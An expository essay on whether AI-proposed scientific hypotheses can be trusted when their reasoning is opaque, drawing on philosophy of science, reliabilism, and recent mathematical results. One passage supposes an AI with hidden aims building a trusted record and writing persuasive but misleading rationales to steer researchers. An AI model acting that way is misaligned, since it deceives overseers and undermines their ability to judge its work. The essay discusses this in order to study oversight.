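# Whether AI-generated scientific hypotheses can be trusted when humans cannot check the intuition behind them

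## Hypotheses whose reasons cannot be stated

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose hypotheses as well as to analyse data. A hypothesis is a claim put forward for testing and not yet established. *AI's black box problem* (Malone) describes a system developed at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that proposes new electronic materials. Robots make and test the materials, and the results guide its next proposals. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) quotes structural biologists who regard the output of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". In many such cases, nobody can explain why the system favoured one proposal over another. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what people may do with such a hypothesis.

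Suppose an AI system gives a laboratory 100 hypotheses, each naming a compound that might kill a drug-resistant bacterium, ranked from most to least promising. The laboratory can test only 20. If it works down from the top, it will test number 3 but not number 60. The system gives only a score for each compound, and the engineers who built it cannot explain why number 3 ranks above number 60. The overseer, meaning the person or group that decides which AI hypotheses to test, believe or act on, has to decide how to use the list without that explanation.

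A learned intuition puts number 3 ahead. This is a tendency, acquired in training or experience, to judge some claims more likely or more promising than others without reasons that anyone can state. Human experts have such tendencies too. In an AI system, they come from how a neural network learns. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can score compounds that were not among its examples, often well. Nobody writes down a rule that one kind of molecule is better than another. If the network has anything like such a rule, it is spread across the weights, and the network outputs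 only the score.

### Open to inspection and still opaque

A process is opaque when a person cannot know or follow its relevant workings, even with full access to its numbers. The usual starting point is Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which concerns simulations, not neural networks. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible, so study can remove only the ordinary kind of opacity. Humphreys considered most computer simulations essentially opaque because no human can examine and justify every step of the computation.

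Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out a weakness in the definition, which is that its result depends on how large an "element" is. If the elements are large, there are few of them and a person can know them all, for example that the network received compound 3 and returned a score. If they are single additions and multiplications, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that any one of them is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits the laboratory better, because its question was a why-question from the start. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that opacity means the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time to make it. An explanation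 of compound 3's score would be no use to the overseer if it arrived after the laboratory had spent its budget.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about how a system works that people tend to confuse. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

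Neural networks show why the separation matters. Creel notes that someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of every unit, at least in a smaller network, and predict the output. Engineers also know the learning algorithm, but they don't know the procedure the network learned, so they lack functional transparency where the overseer wants it. Run transparency is still useful because it can reveal faults that studying the code would not. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data. Similarly, if a typing error in the data file moved number 3 up the list, the record of that run is the place to find it.

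Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, calls a deep network a "mathematical glass box", a term borrowed from another author. Every operation in it can be seen and computed, which Zerilli calls being tractable. A system is intelligible if a trained person can also make sense of it by inspection, and fathomable if that person can hold the whole of it in mind at once. A simple linear formula is all three, a long list of rules is intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is only tractable. Zerilli's table of systems puts humans in the same row as deep networks.

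### Experts who know more than they can tell

The main theme of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was that humans belong in that row. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." The stock example is riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the rule that cyclists follow. To correct a lean, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorizing it doesn't help anyone stay upright.

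Intellectual work also involves what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Medical students read lists of symptoms but then need months at the bedside before they can recognise the disease. Taxonomists take years to learn to classify a new insect. Polanyi thought scientific hunches were of the same kind, and described intuition as "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right".

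One experiment that Polanyi cites as evidence bears closely on AI. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. Their behaviour showed that they had learned something true, though their own account of it was mistaken. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.

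If unstated reasons were enough to disqualify a judgment, laboratories would have to ignore their best chemists, so the ranked list cannot be dismissed on that ground alone. The comparison with human experts shows that a judgment without stated reasons can reflect knowledge, but not that this one does. Colleagues have watched a senior chemist's earlier hunches succeed and fail, and they know roughly what the chemist has seen and where the hunches become unreliable. A new system has no such history, and its score for number 3 may rest on cues that no chemist would think of, some of them accidents of the training data. But engineers can study a network in ways they cannot study a chemist. They can copy it, feed it altered inputs a million times and change its weights to see what happens.

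### Discovery, justification and pursuit

Polanyi held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea, and that no firm rules govern how a scientist verifies or refutes one. Many philosophers would accept the first claim but reject the second, because they separate the context of discovery from the context of justification. The context of discovery is the process by which an idea comes to be proposed, and the context of justification consists of the tests and arguments by which it comes to be accepted. Mizrahi notes in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* that writers usually trace the distinction to Hans Reichenbach in 1938 and to Karl Popper, though it is probably older.

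The usual example, which Mizrahi also uses, is the German chemist August Kekulé. Kekulé said that the idea of benzene as a ring came to him in a dream about a snake swallowing its tail. The dream is part of how he discovered the hypothesis, and is not evidence for or against it. Chemists accepted the ring structure for reasons unrelated to the dream.

By this division, the scores on the laboratory's list belong to discovery, and the experiments that follow belong to justification. The choice of which 20 compounds to test falls between the two, in a stage philosophers call pursuit. Larry Laudan's work in the 1970s did much to draw attention to this stage. Pursuing an idea means spending effort on testing it, which requires much less support than accepting it. Sometimes it is reasonable to pursue an idea that is probably false, because ruling it out takes little effort or because the attempt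 will improve a technique.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues turn this into a small calculation. Pursuit of a hypothesis *H* can end in acceptance, in rejection, or with the matter undecided. Each ending has some value for knowledge, some cost, and some probability given that the laboratory goes ahead. The worth of pursuing *H* is the expected value minus the expected cost:

worth(*H*) = Σ Pr(ending | pursue *H*) × [value(ending) − cost(ending)]

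Suppose that accepting hypothesis 3 would be worth 50 units to the laboratory, rejecting it would be worth 5, and an inconclusive result would be worth nothing. The experiment costs 8 units, and the probabilities are 10% for acceptance, 80% for rejection and 10% for an inconclusive result. The expected value is 5 + 4 + 0 = 9, which exceeds the cost by 1, so the hypothesis is worth testing even though nobody should believe it on a 10% chance of acceptance. If the experiment cost 12 units, it would not be worth doing.

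With 100 candidates and 20 places, number 3 needs more than a positive figure, because it also has to beat its rivals. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whom Curtis-Trudel and colleagues quote, complained that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while testing each one is very costly. AI adds to their number. The system's unexplained score affects the calculation mainly through the probability of acceptance. The score is useful if compounds with high scores pass more often than compounds with low ones, which an overseer can investigate without knowing the reason for any single score.

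### What "cannot check" and "trust" can mean

People who complain that they cannot check an AI system's reasoning may have quite different troubles in mind.

An AI system may give no reasons for a hypothesis, as with the bare scores on the laboratory's list. Creel describes a similar problem at the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and the sorting procedure keeps only 100 of them. Physicists on one experiment considered giving part of the sorting to deep networks, but nobody could reconstruct from the networks' choices why one collision counted as interesting and another did not. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". Others are less worried about models they can't interpret. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that being able to reproduce a result matters more than being able to interpret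 the model.

Sometimes the system does supply reasons, but they may not be the real ones. A language model asked about number 3 will readily write a fluent paragraph on cell walls and binding sites. That paragraph is a stated rationale, meaning the reasons a system gives for a hypothesis, whether or not they produced it. Zerilli observes that techniques for explaining networks often yield explanations that people can understand but that don't accurately reflect how the network computes its answer. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects were in much the same position when they named the wrong syllables. For an overseer, such an explanation can be worse than none, because a plausible paragraph inspires more confidence than a bare number. Only experiments on the model can show how often the stated reasons differ from the actual ones.

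The reasons may instead be genuine but too long or too advanced for the overseer to follow. Beisbart's example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken's proof used a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations each had a certain property, which no human could do by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could not survey the proof. Paul Teller replied that they had surveyed it, with a computer's help. This disagreement matters for scalable oversight, the family of methods for supervising AI work that people could not judge well unaided. Those methods make sense only if people can check work using a tool they cannot fully check.

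"Trust" is just as loose a word. An overseer who trusts the list enough to test number 3 risks some money and a few weeks. Believing number 3 means treating it as true, citing it and building further work on it. Acting on it might mean giving the compound to patients. Each of these usually needs more support than the last, but there are exceptions. A doctor whose patient is dying and has no other option may act on a hypothesis without believing it. And some tests are themselves dangerous, for instance if the compound at number 3 might be a potent toxin.

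There are four views on what an overseer needs before taking any of these steps. The first is that the origin of a hypothesis is no evidence for it, and only transparent testing can justify accepting it. Mizrahi holds this view about opaque systems. The second is that when a source has been right often enough, people have some reason to believe its next answer. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* defends a related theory, computational reliabilism, in which the justification for an algorithm's results comes from outside its inner workings. The third view is more demanding. It holds that people need reasons they can understand, because without them they can't explain a result or easily notice when it is wrong. Creel's case for transparency lends support to this view. The fourth, from AI safety research, is that the overseer must also ask what the system's training rewarded, because a system with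 aims of its own could build up a good record and write persuasive reasons while steering the laboratory toward research its scientists would not choose.

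## The view that only the test matters

Suppose the laboratory tests compound 3 and it kills the bacterium. The engineers still cannot explain why the network ranked it above compound 60. People who hold that only the test matters consider this ignorance harmless after the test, because the laboratory can base its claim on the experiment and ignore the score.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives a full defence of this position, and Mizrahi draws a rule for scientists from much the same ideas. The argument they share is short:

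1. The support for a scientific claim comes from the tests and arguments that people can bring for it.
2. Those tests come out the same wherever the claim came from.
3. So the opacity of an AI system takes nothing away from the support for a claim that the system suggested.

The opening premise describes ordinary practice. Referees ask about controls and sample sizes, not what the chemist was doing when the idea occurred to them. The premise about tests seems even harder to dispute, since compound 3 would kill the bacterium just as well if the laboratory had picked it at random. But the conclusion covers only claims that have passed a test, so it gives no reason to trust the 80 compounds that the laboratory never tried.

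Duede was answering philosophers, including Creel and Zerilli, who worry about what scientists lose when they cannot see how their models work. Duede agrees that deep networks are opaque and that this is a serious problem whenever scientists treat a network's output as a finding, because a finding needs reasons and nobody can evaluate reasons that lie only inside the network. But scientists can also use an output as a hint about where to look. They then need to justify only the hypothesis they eventually put forward, and they do that by other means. Duede thinks that a network's accuracy on fresh data is reason enough to follow the hint, although most disciplines require more than that for a finding.

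Scientists also accept human discoveries without an account of the intuition behind them. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman give the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967 was a second-year doctoral student monitoring a new radio telescope. She noticed a recurring mark on the chart paper, which she called "scruff", but could not explain what it meant. The mark turned out to be the signal of the first known pulsar, and astronomers did not need her to explain how she had recognised it as unusual before they accepted that pulsars exist.

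### Judging a claim by its origin

The argument draws on an old rule of logic against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as settling whether it is true. Mizrahi borrows the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of dismissing the theory of relativity because Albert Einstein was Jewish. The philosopher Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach had such cases in mind when he separated discovery from justification in 1938. On Giere's reading, Reichenbach wanted a theory of knowledge that left no room for a difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science.

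Accepting a claim because of its origin is the same fallacy as rejecting it for that reason. Mizrahi therefore argues that scientists should not dismiss an idea because a black box produced it, but that as long as AI systems remain black boxes, scientists should use them only in discovery and not in justification. On this view, the fact that a computer produced a claim should not count in the claim's favor. Mizrahi cites the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba* ("take nobody's word for it"), and also raises a practical worry about "agency laundering", in which people escape responsibility for a mistake by blaming the machine.

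Mizrahi overstates the case in writing that nobody can test or confirm the outputs of a black box because nobody can explain how it works. Yet Mizrahi also tells scientists to test such ideas by established methods, whatever their origin, and this is the sensible position. A laboratory can find out whether compound 3 kills bacteria without knowing anything about networks. On this view, opacity rules out using a network's output as the test. If the laboratory used one network to propose compounds and another to judge from microscope images which bacteria had died, the second use would break the rule.

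That makes the rule quite demanding. But Mizrahi allows that an idea's origin may sometimes bear on its truth, and says that people should then assess the origin as part of the justification.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's main example comes from pure mathematics. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a neural network helped mathematicians and DeepMind researchers find a new theorem about knots.

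In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number, and others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. The group suspected that the geometry was connected with the signature but had no idea how.

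They computed both kinds of invariant for a large collection of knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. On knots outside the training set it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it never missed by more than 2. So there was probably a connection, but the accuracy alone gave no clue to its form. To find the influential inputs, the group measured how sharply the network's error responded to a small change in each one. For the input *x*ᵢ they computed

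*r*ᵢ = average over all knots of |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

where *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Three inputs stood out, and a new network that received only those three did as well as the original. All three describe a tube-shaped surface around the knot. A number *λ* gives the distance covered in going once along the knot, and a complex number *μ*, whose two parts are the other two inputs, gives the displacement in going once around the tube.

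From here the mathematicians worked largely by hand. They combined the three inputs into a new quantity, the natural slope, defined as the real part of *λ*/*μ*, and saw that it ran close to twice the signature. A straight-line formula based on the slope alone also reached 78%, so it captured everything the network had extracted. In the companion paper that contains the proof, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), Davies, Juhász and colleagues give the example of a knot with signature −8 and slope −18.6, where twice the signature is −16. Writing *σ* for the signature, the group first conjectured that the gap between the two could grow no faster than the volume:

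|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

Several large datasets agreed with this conjecture, and it is false. The group built about 36,000 knots of a special kind, chosen to break it, and found counterexamples among them. The corrected version includes the injectivity radius, inj(*K*), which is small when the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere:

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

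They proved this one by constructing a surface whose edge is the knot, bounding its complexity, and applying an older theorem of Gordon and Litherland, which gives the signature from any such surface. The proof doesn't use the network, so a mathematician who had never heard of machine learning could check every line, and this is Duede's whole point.

Duede considers the objection that the case may depend on transparency after all, because the group did look inside the network, in a way, when they measured which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the measurement concerned only the inputs, which were never hidden, and that the group could have found the best ones by trying combinations. The reply is sound, since a dozen inputs yield only 220 sets of three. But it also makes the network look less important, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis noticed. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*,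 Davis (2021) divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in two of them. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, and that the network only indicated which features seemed to matter.

The knot theorem shows that the final justification for a result need not depend on the opaque tool that helped find it. But it is an easy case, because people had replaced the network's learned intuition with a formula they understood before anyone had to accept the result. In a harder case, an AI system would produce the hypothesis and its users could judge it only by the test.

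### Hard to find and quick to check

Such a case arose in mathematics on July 19, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false and gave a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions such a map takes three numbers and returns three others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near a given point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map never merges two points that lie close together in that neighbourhood. Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must always have a polynomial inverse. If it has one, it can never merge two points, however far apart they are.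 Alpöge's map is

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a short calculation can confirm. Yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero. A map that sends three points to one has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones.

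The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), concluded that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18, and 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 to adjust.

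The experts also did not know how the model had found the counterexample. *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, which Monash Lens published that week, noted that nobody had made the prompts or the model's output public. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. This did not delay acceptance. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that a computer check was complete by the time he woke up the next morning.

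Explanations came afterwards. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that another mathematician had an infinite family of counterexamples within a day, and that a third had a geometric explanation by July 23. In September van den Essen published a derivation by hand, which starts from the polynomial *x* + *x*²*y*, adds the term *x*³*z*, and makes the simplest available choice at every later step. The result is Alpöge's map, apart from a change of scale. Van den Essen admits having first assumed that extending *x* + *x*²*y* to a counterexample in three dimensions was too much to hope for, so a specialist's intuition had pointed away from the answer.

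This is about the strongest evidence for the view. The source was opaque and its users had no rationale to examine, but this didn't matter because the test was so easy to run and so decisive.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Few problems have answers of this kind. The research group Epoch AI points out that most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no single object to check. AI systems can now write proofs so long that nobody will read them, and mathematicians increasingly rely on proof assistants as a result. These programs, of which Lean is the best known, check a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language.

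The extreme example is from November 2026, when Alpöge, again working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified it within a day. Their checks answered four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before: whether the Lean statement means the same as the one mathematicians write in words, whether the code compiles, whether it ends in the right theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking.

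Bugs in proof checkers are a real concern. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bogus proof that relied on a flaw in Lean. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the flaw about three hours after the report and repaired the rest within five days. The bogus proof used a feature that requires people to trust Lean's compiler as well, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed this. People still have to check the proof checker itself, but it is one program, which they can study for years and compare with others. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) made such a comparison by verifying the map in a different proof assistant, Isabelle.

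No program can settle whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose a theorem holds that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way. If the person or system translating it into Lean drops the words "in exactly one way", Lean will still certify a proof of only half the theorem. Something similar happened in November 2025, when an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025), Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was right before everyone got excited. Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and the version without it was much easier.

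Here a formal proof does save people work, because definitions are shorter than proofs. To rely on the Isabelle result, a reader needs to check only the page or two that define a polynomial, a partial derivative and an inverse. The reader would also see that Ramos and colleagues make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

People also have to decide whether a result matters. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Columbia University mathematician Andrew Blumberg said of the Jacobian result, "You want to learn something from the answer." That is a fair complaint about the counterexample's value, but it is no reason to doubt that the counterexample is correct, and defenders of this view claim only that a test can establish correctness.

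### Noisy tests and the hit rate of the source

Most sciences have nothing like Lean and test hypotheses against data instead, as in Duede's other case, which is about earthquakes. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The score was the probability that a place with an aftershock received a higher prediction than a place without one. The network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory 0.583, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then found three known physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. Duede argues that the revised theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it agrees with basic physics, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did. That may well be right,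 but the theory rests on a limited set of records. A false theory can fit such records by luck, just as the false conjecture about knots agreed with several large datasets.

Once luck can produce a pass, the source of a hypothesis starts to matter. Suppose the laboratory's experiment has a power of 0.8, meaning that it detects 80% of the compounds that really work, and a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of useless compounds pass anyway. Let *p* be the prior probability, which is how likely a compound was to work before the experiment. If the laboratory knows nothing else about the compounds, *p* is the hit rate of whoever proposed them, the share of their hypotheses that turn out true. Out of all the compounds tested, a share 0.8*p* will work and pass, and a share 0.05(1 − *p*) will pass without working. The share of passes that are genuine is therefore

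0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

For 1,000 compounds from each of three sources, this gives:

| Hit rate of the source | Compounds that work | Of these, pass | Useless compounds that pass | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 30% | 300 | 240 | 35 | 87% |

The experiment and its result, a pass, are the same in every row. But a scientist who believed every pass would be wrong about six times in seven with the worst source of hypotheses and about one time in eight with the best.

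This weakens the argument's opening premise. It may still be true that tests come out the same wherever a claim came from. But after a noisy test, support for the claim depends on both the result and the prior probability, and the source bears on the prior. Reasoning this way doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because it treats the origin as evidence rather than as decisive. Mizrahi already allows for such evidence by saying that an origin that bears on truth belongs in the justification. But then the hit rate of a black box belongs there too, even though the rule was meant to keep black boxes out of justification.

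A defender could answer that the prior probability should come from chemistry and not from a network's reputation. That is right for compounds that chemists can assess. But the laboratory bought the system to find compounds its chemists would not have thought of, and for many of those the system's hit rate is the best available estimate.

The formula also explains why the mathematical cases were so persuasive. When the false positive rate is practically zero, nearly all passes are genuine unless the hit rate is also tiny. The Jacobian counterexample would therefore have been just as convincing from a source that had been wrong a thousand times before.

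The premise that a test works equally well wherever a hypothesis comes from can also fail. Suppose the experiment detects dead bacteria by a glow, and some useless compounds glow by themselves. If the engineers trained the network on earlier results from the same experiment, it will have learned to favour compounds that produce a glow, whether or not they kill bacteria. The useless compounds on its list would then pass more often than useless compounds in general. If they passed 20% of the time instead of 5%, only 31% of the passes from a source with a 10% hit rate would be genuine, compared with 64% in the table. A chemist who picked compounds by reading about cell walls would be unlikely to make errors that matched the experiment's so closely.

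### What more testing can buy

Someone who holds that only the test matters can accept all of these calculations and reply that the tests should be better. The obvious improvement is replication. Each pass multiplies the odds that a compound works by 0.8/0.05, or 16. A compound from the 1% source starts at odds of 1 to 99, and two independent passes raise its probability of working to 72%. The same two passes give 97% for the 10% source and 99% for the 30% source. Requiring two passes also rejects some good compounds, since only 64% of those that work will pass twice.

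The laboratory could instead raise the threshold so that only 0.5% of useless compounds pass. If the power stays at 0.8, a compound that passes once is then 62% likely to work if it came from the poorest source, and 95% likely if it came from the 10% source. Keeping the power at 0.8 costs more money, because a simple one-sided comparison of averages then needs nearly twice as many measurements. Neither remedy would catch the glowing compounds, because they would glow again in a repeat of the same experiment, and only a different kind of experiment would expose them.

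More testing makes the source matter less, but how much testing is enough still depends on the source. To be at least 95% sure of a compound, the laboratory needs to see it pass twice if the source's hit rate is 10% and three times if it is 1%. An overseer who doesn't know the hit rate can still ignore the source by assuming a very low rate and paying for the extra experiments. This is a consistent way to hold the view that only the test matters, and a good one where tests are cheap.

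The overseer could also estimate the hit rate from the laboratory's own results. If 125 out of 1,000 compounds pass, working backwards through the formula gives a hit rate of 10%, without anyone examining the network's internals. Twenty tests are far too few for this, because a list with no working compounds would still produce at least one pass in 20 tests nearly two times out of three. An overseer who keeps such a tally has also begun to rely on a track record, which is a different view of what justifies trust.

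A laboratory that cannot afford more tests can still withhold judgment. It can treat a compound that has passed one test as a candidate for a second test rather than as a drug. Scientists who did this would publish fewer false results. The approach works as long as nothing forces a decision before the next test.

### Hypotheses that nobody can test in time

Some hypotheses never get a proper test, and others get one too late. Suppose an AI system trained on millions of health records proposes that a common food preservative causes dementia 30 years later. A controlled trial would take three decades, and no ethics committee would let researchers feed people a suspected poison. Or suppose a system predicts that a particular fault will rupture this month. By the time the prediction has been tested, it has lost most of its use.

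The advice to withhold belief still applies, but a food regulator also has to decide what to do, and leaving the preservative on the shelves has consequences, just as banning it does. Duede in effect concedes this by exempting high-stakes decisions from the argument, acknowledging that when people act directly on a network's output, its opacity is a real problem that the distinction between discovery and justification does not remove. Mizrahi touches on the question in a footnote, after a reviewer asked whether refusing to use black-box AI could ever be immoral. Mizrahi answers that it depends on one's ethical theory and that a utilitarian might say it could.

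In practice the regulator would have weaker tests, such as studies in mice or comparisons between countries that do and don't use the preservative. Suppose such a study detects half of the real dangers and raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless substances. A positive study would then make this warning 22% likely to be true if 10% of the system's warnings are true, and 52% likely if 30% are. The study multiplies the odds by only 2.5, so the regulator's conclusion depends heavily on how often the system has been right before.

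## The view that a good track record is enough

For the food regulator, the AI system's record only changed the odds. Some philosophers go further and think that if a source is right often enough, people may believe what it produces without testing each claim, even if nobody can explain how the source works.

The theory behind this view is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains his principle that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Goldman left the exact proportion vague, though it has to be well over half. Wishful thinking does not meet this standard, but eyesight and memory do, so people had justified beliefs about what they saw long before anyone understood how the eye works.

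By this standard the laboratory's ranked list does badly. If 10% of the compounds on it work, a scientist who believed that all of them work would be wrong about nine out of ten, even though the list might be an excellent guide to what to test. But a reliabilist can also assess the network and the experiment as a single process. For a source with a 30% hit rate, 87% of the compounds that pass the laboratory's experiment work, so a network with that hit rate is fairly reliable when combined with the experiment, though not on its own.

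### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known objection to reliabilism comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 described a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. A reliable process produced the belief, yet BonJour thought it obvious that Norman isn't justified in holding it.

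In Keith Lehrer's version, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes at length, a tiny device replaces the psychic power. A surgeon implants it in Mr Truetemp's head, where it measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp does not know the device exists. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never looks at a thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denies that he knows it.

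Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles entries on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception, so people condemn Norman's belief even when they are told that his power works. James Beebe, in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (2004), found that real people who had acquired a new sense needed a long and difficult period of adaptation. Truetemp's surgeon must therefore have done far more than implant a device under his scalp, and Beebe reports that readers who realise this no longer think his beliefs unjustified. The intuition may not be very stable anyway. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, in *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (2008), found that people's verdicts on Truetemp changed with the examples they had read beforehand.

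*Belief Ownership without Authorship* gives the diagnosis most useful to an overseer, which is that Norman and Truetemp seem to be right only by good luck. Neither has any reason to think his source reliable. A laboratory is better placed because it knows that its network exists and can compare the outputs with experiments. If Truetemp had checked a thermometer on 200 days and found his thoughts correct every time, few people would deny that he knew the temperature on day 201. So the two cases do not refute the track-record view, provided that somebody has kept the record.

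Someone who relies on a track record also needs an independent check of the results. Jonathan Vogel's example is a driver called Roxanne who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and after many readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate. But she never checks the tank without the gauge, so she could not have discovered an error. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it graded its network's predictions against labels supplied by the same network.

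### Signs that a system is reliable

Goldman's theory does not require the believer to show that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, add this requirement for scientists who use computer simulations. In their version, computational reliabilism, a reliable simulation can justify belief in its results even if no human could follow every step, but researchers must have reasons for calling a method reliable.

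Durán and Formanek list four sources for these reasons. The first is verification and validation. Engineers verify that a program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements. The second is robustness, which means that differently built models agree. In their example, one simulation of an epidemic in Italy modeled individual people and another modeled whole regional populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that 5–10% more of the population would catch the disease. The third source is the history of a technique, including its failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak support by itself.

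Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, and argues that reliability is more than a track record. The system must tend to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up. Durán's cautionary example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the measure that the aftershock researchers used, where guessing scores 0.5. To check that it had not just memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

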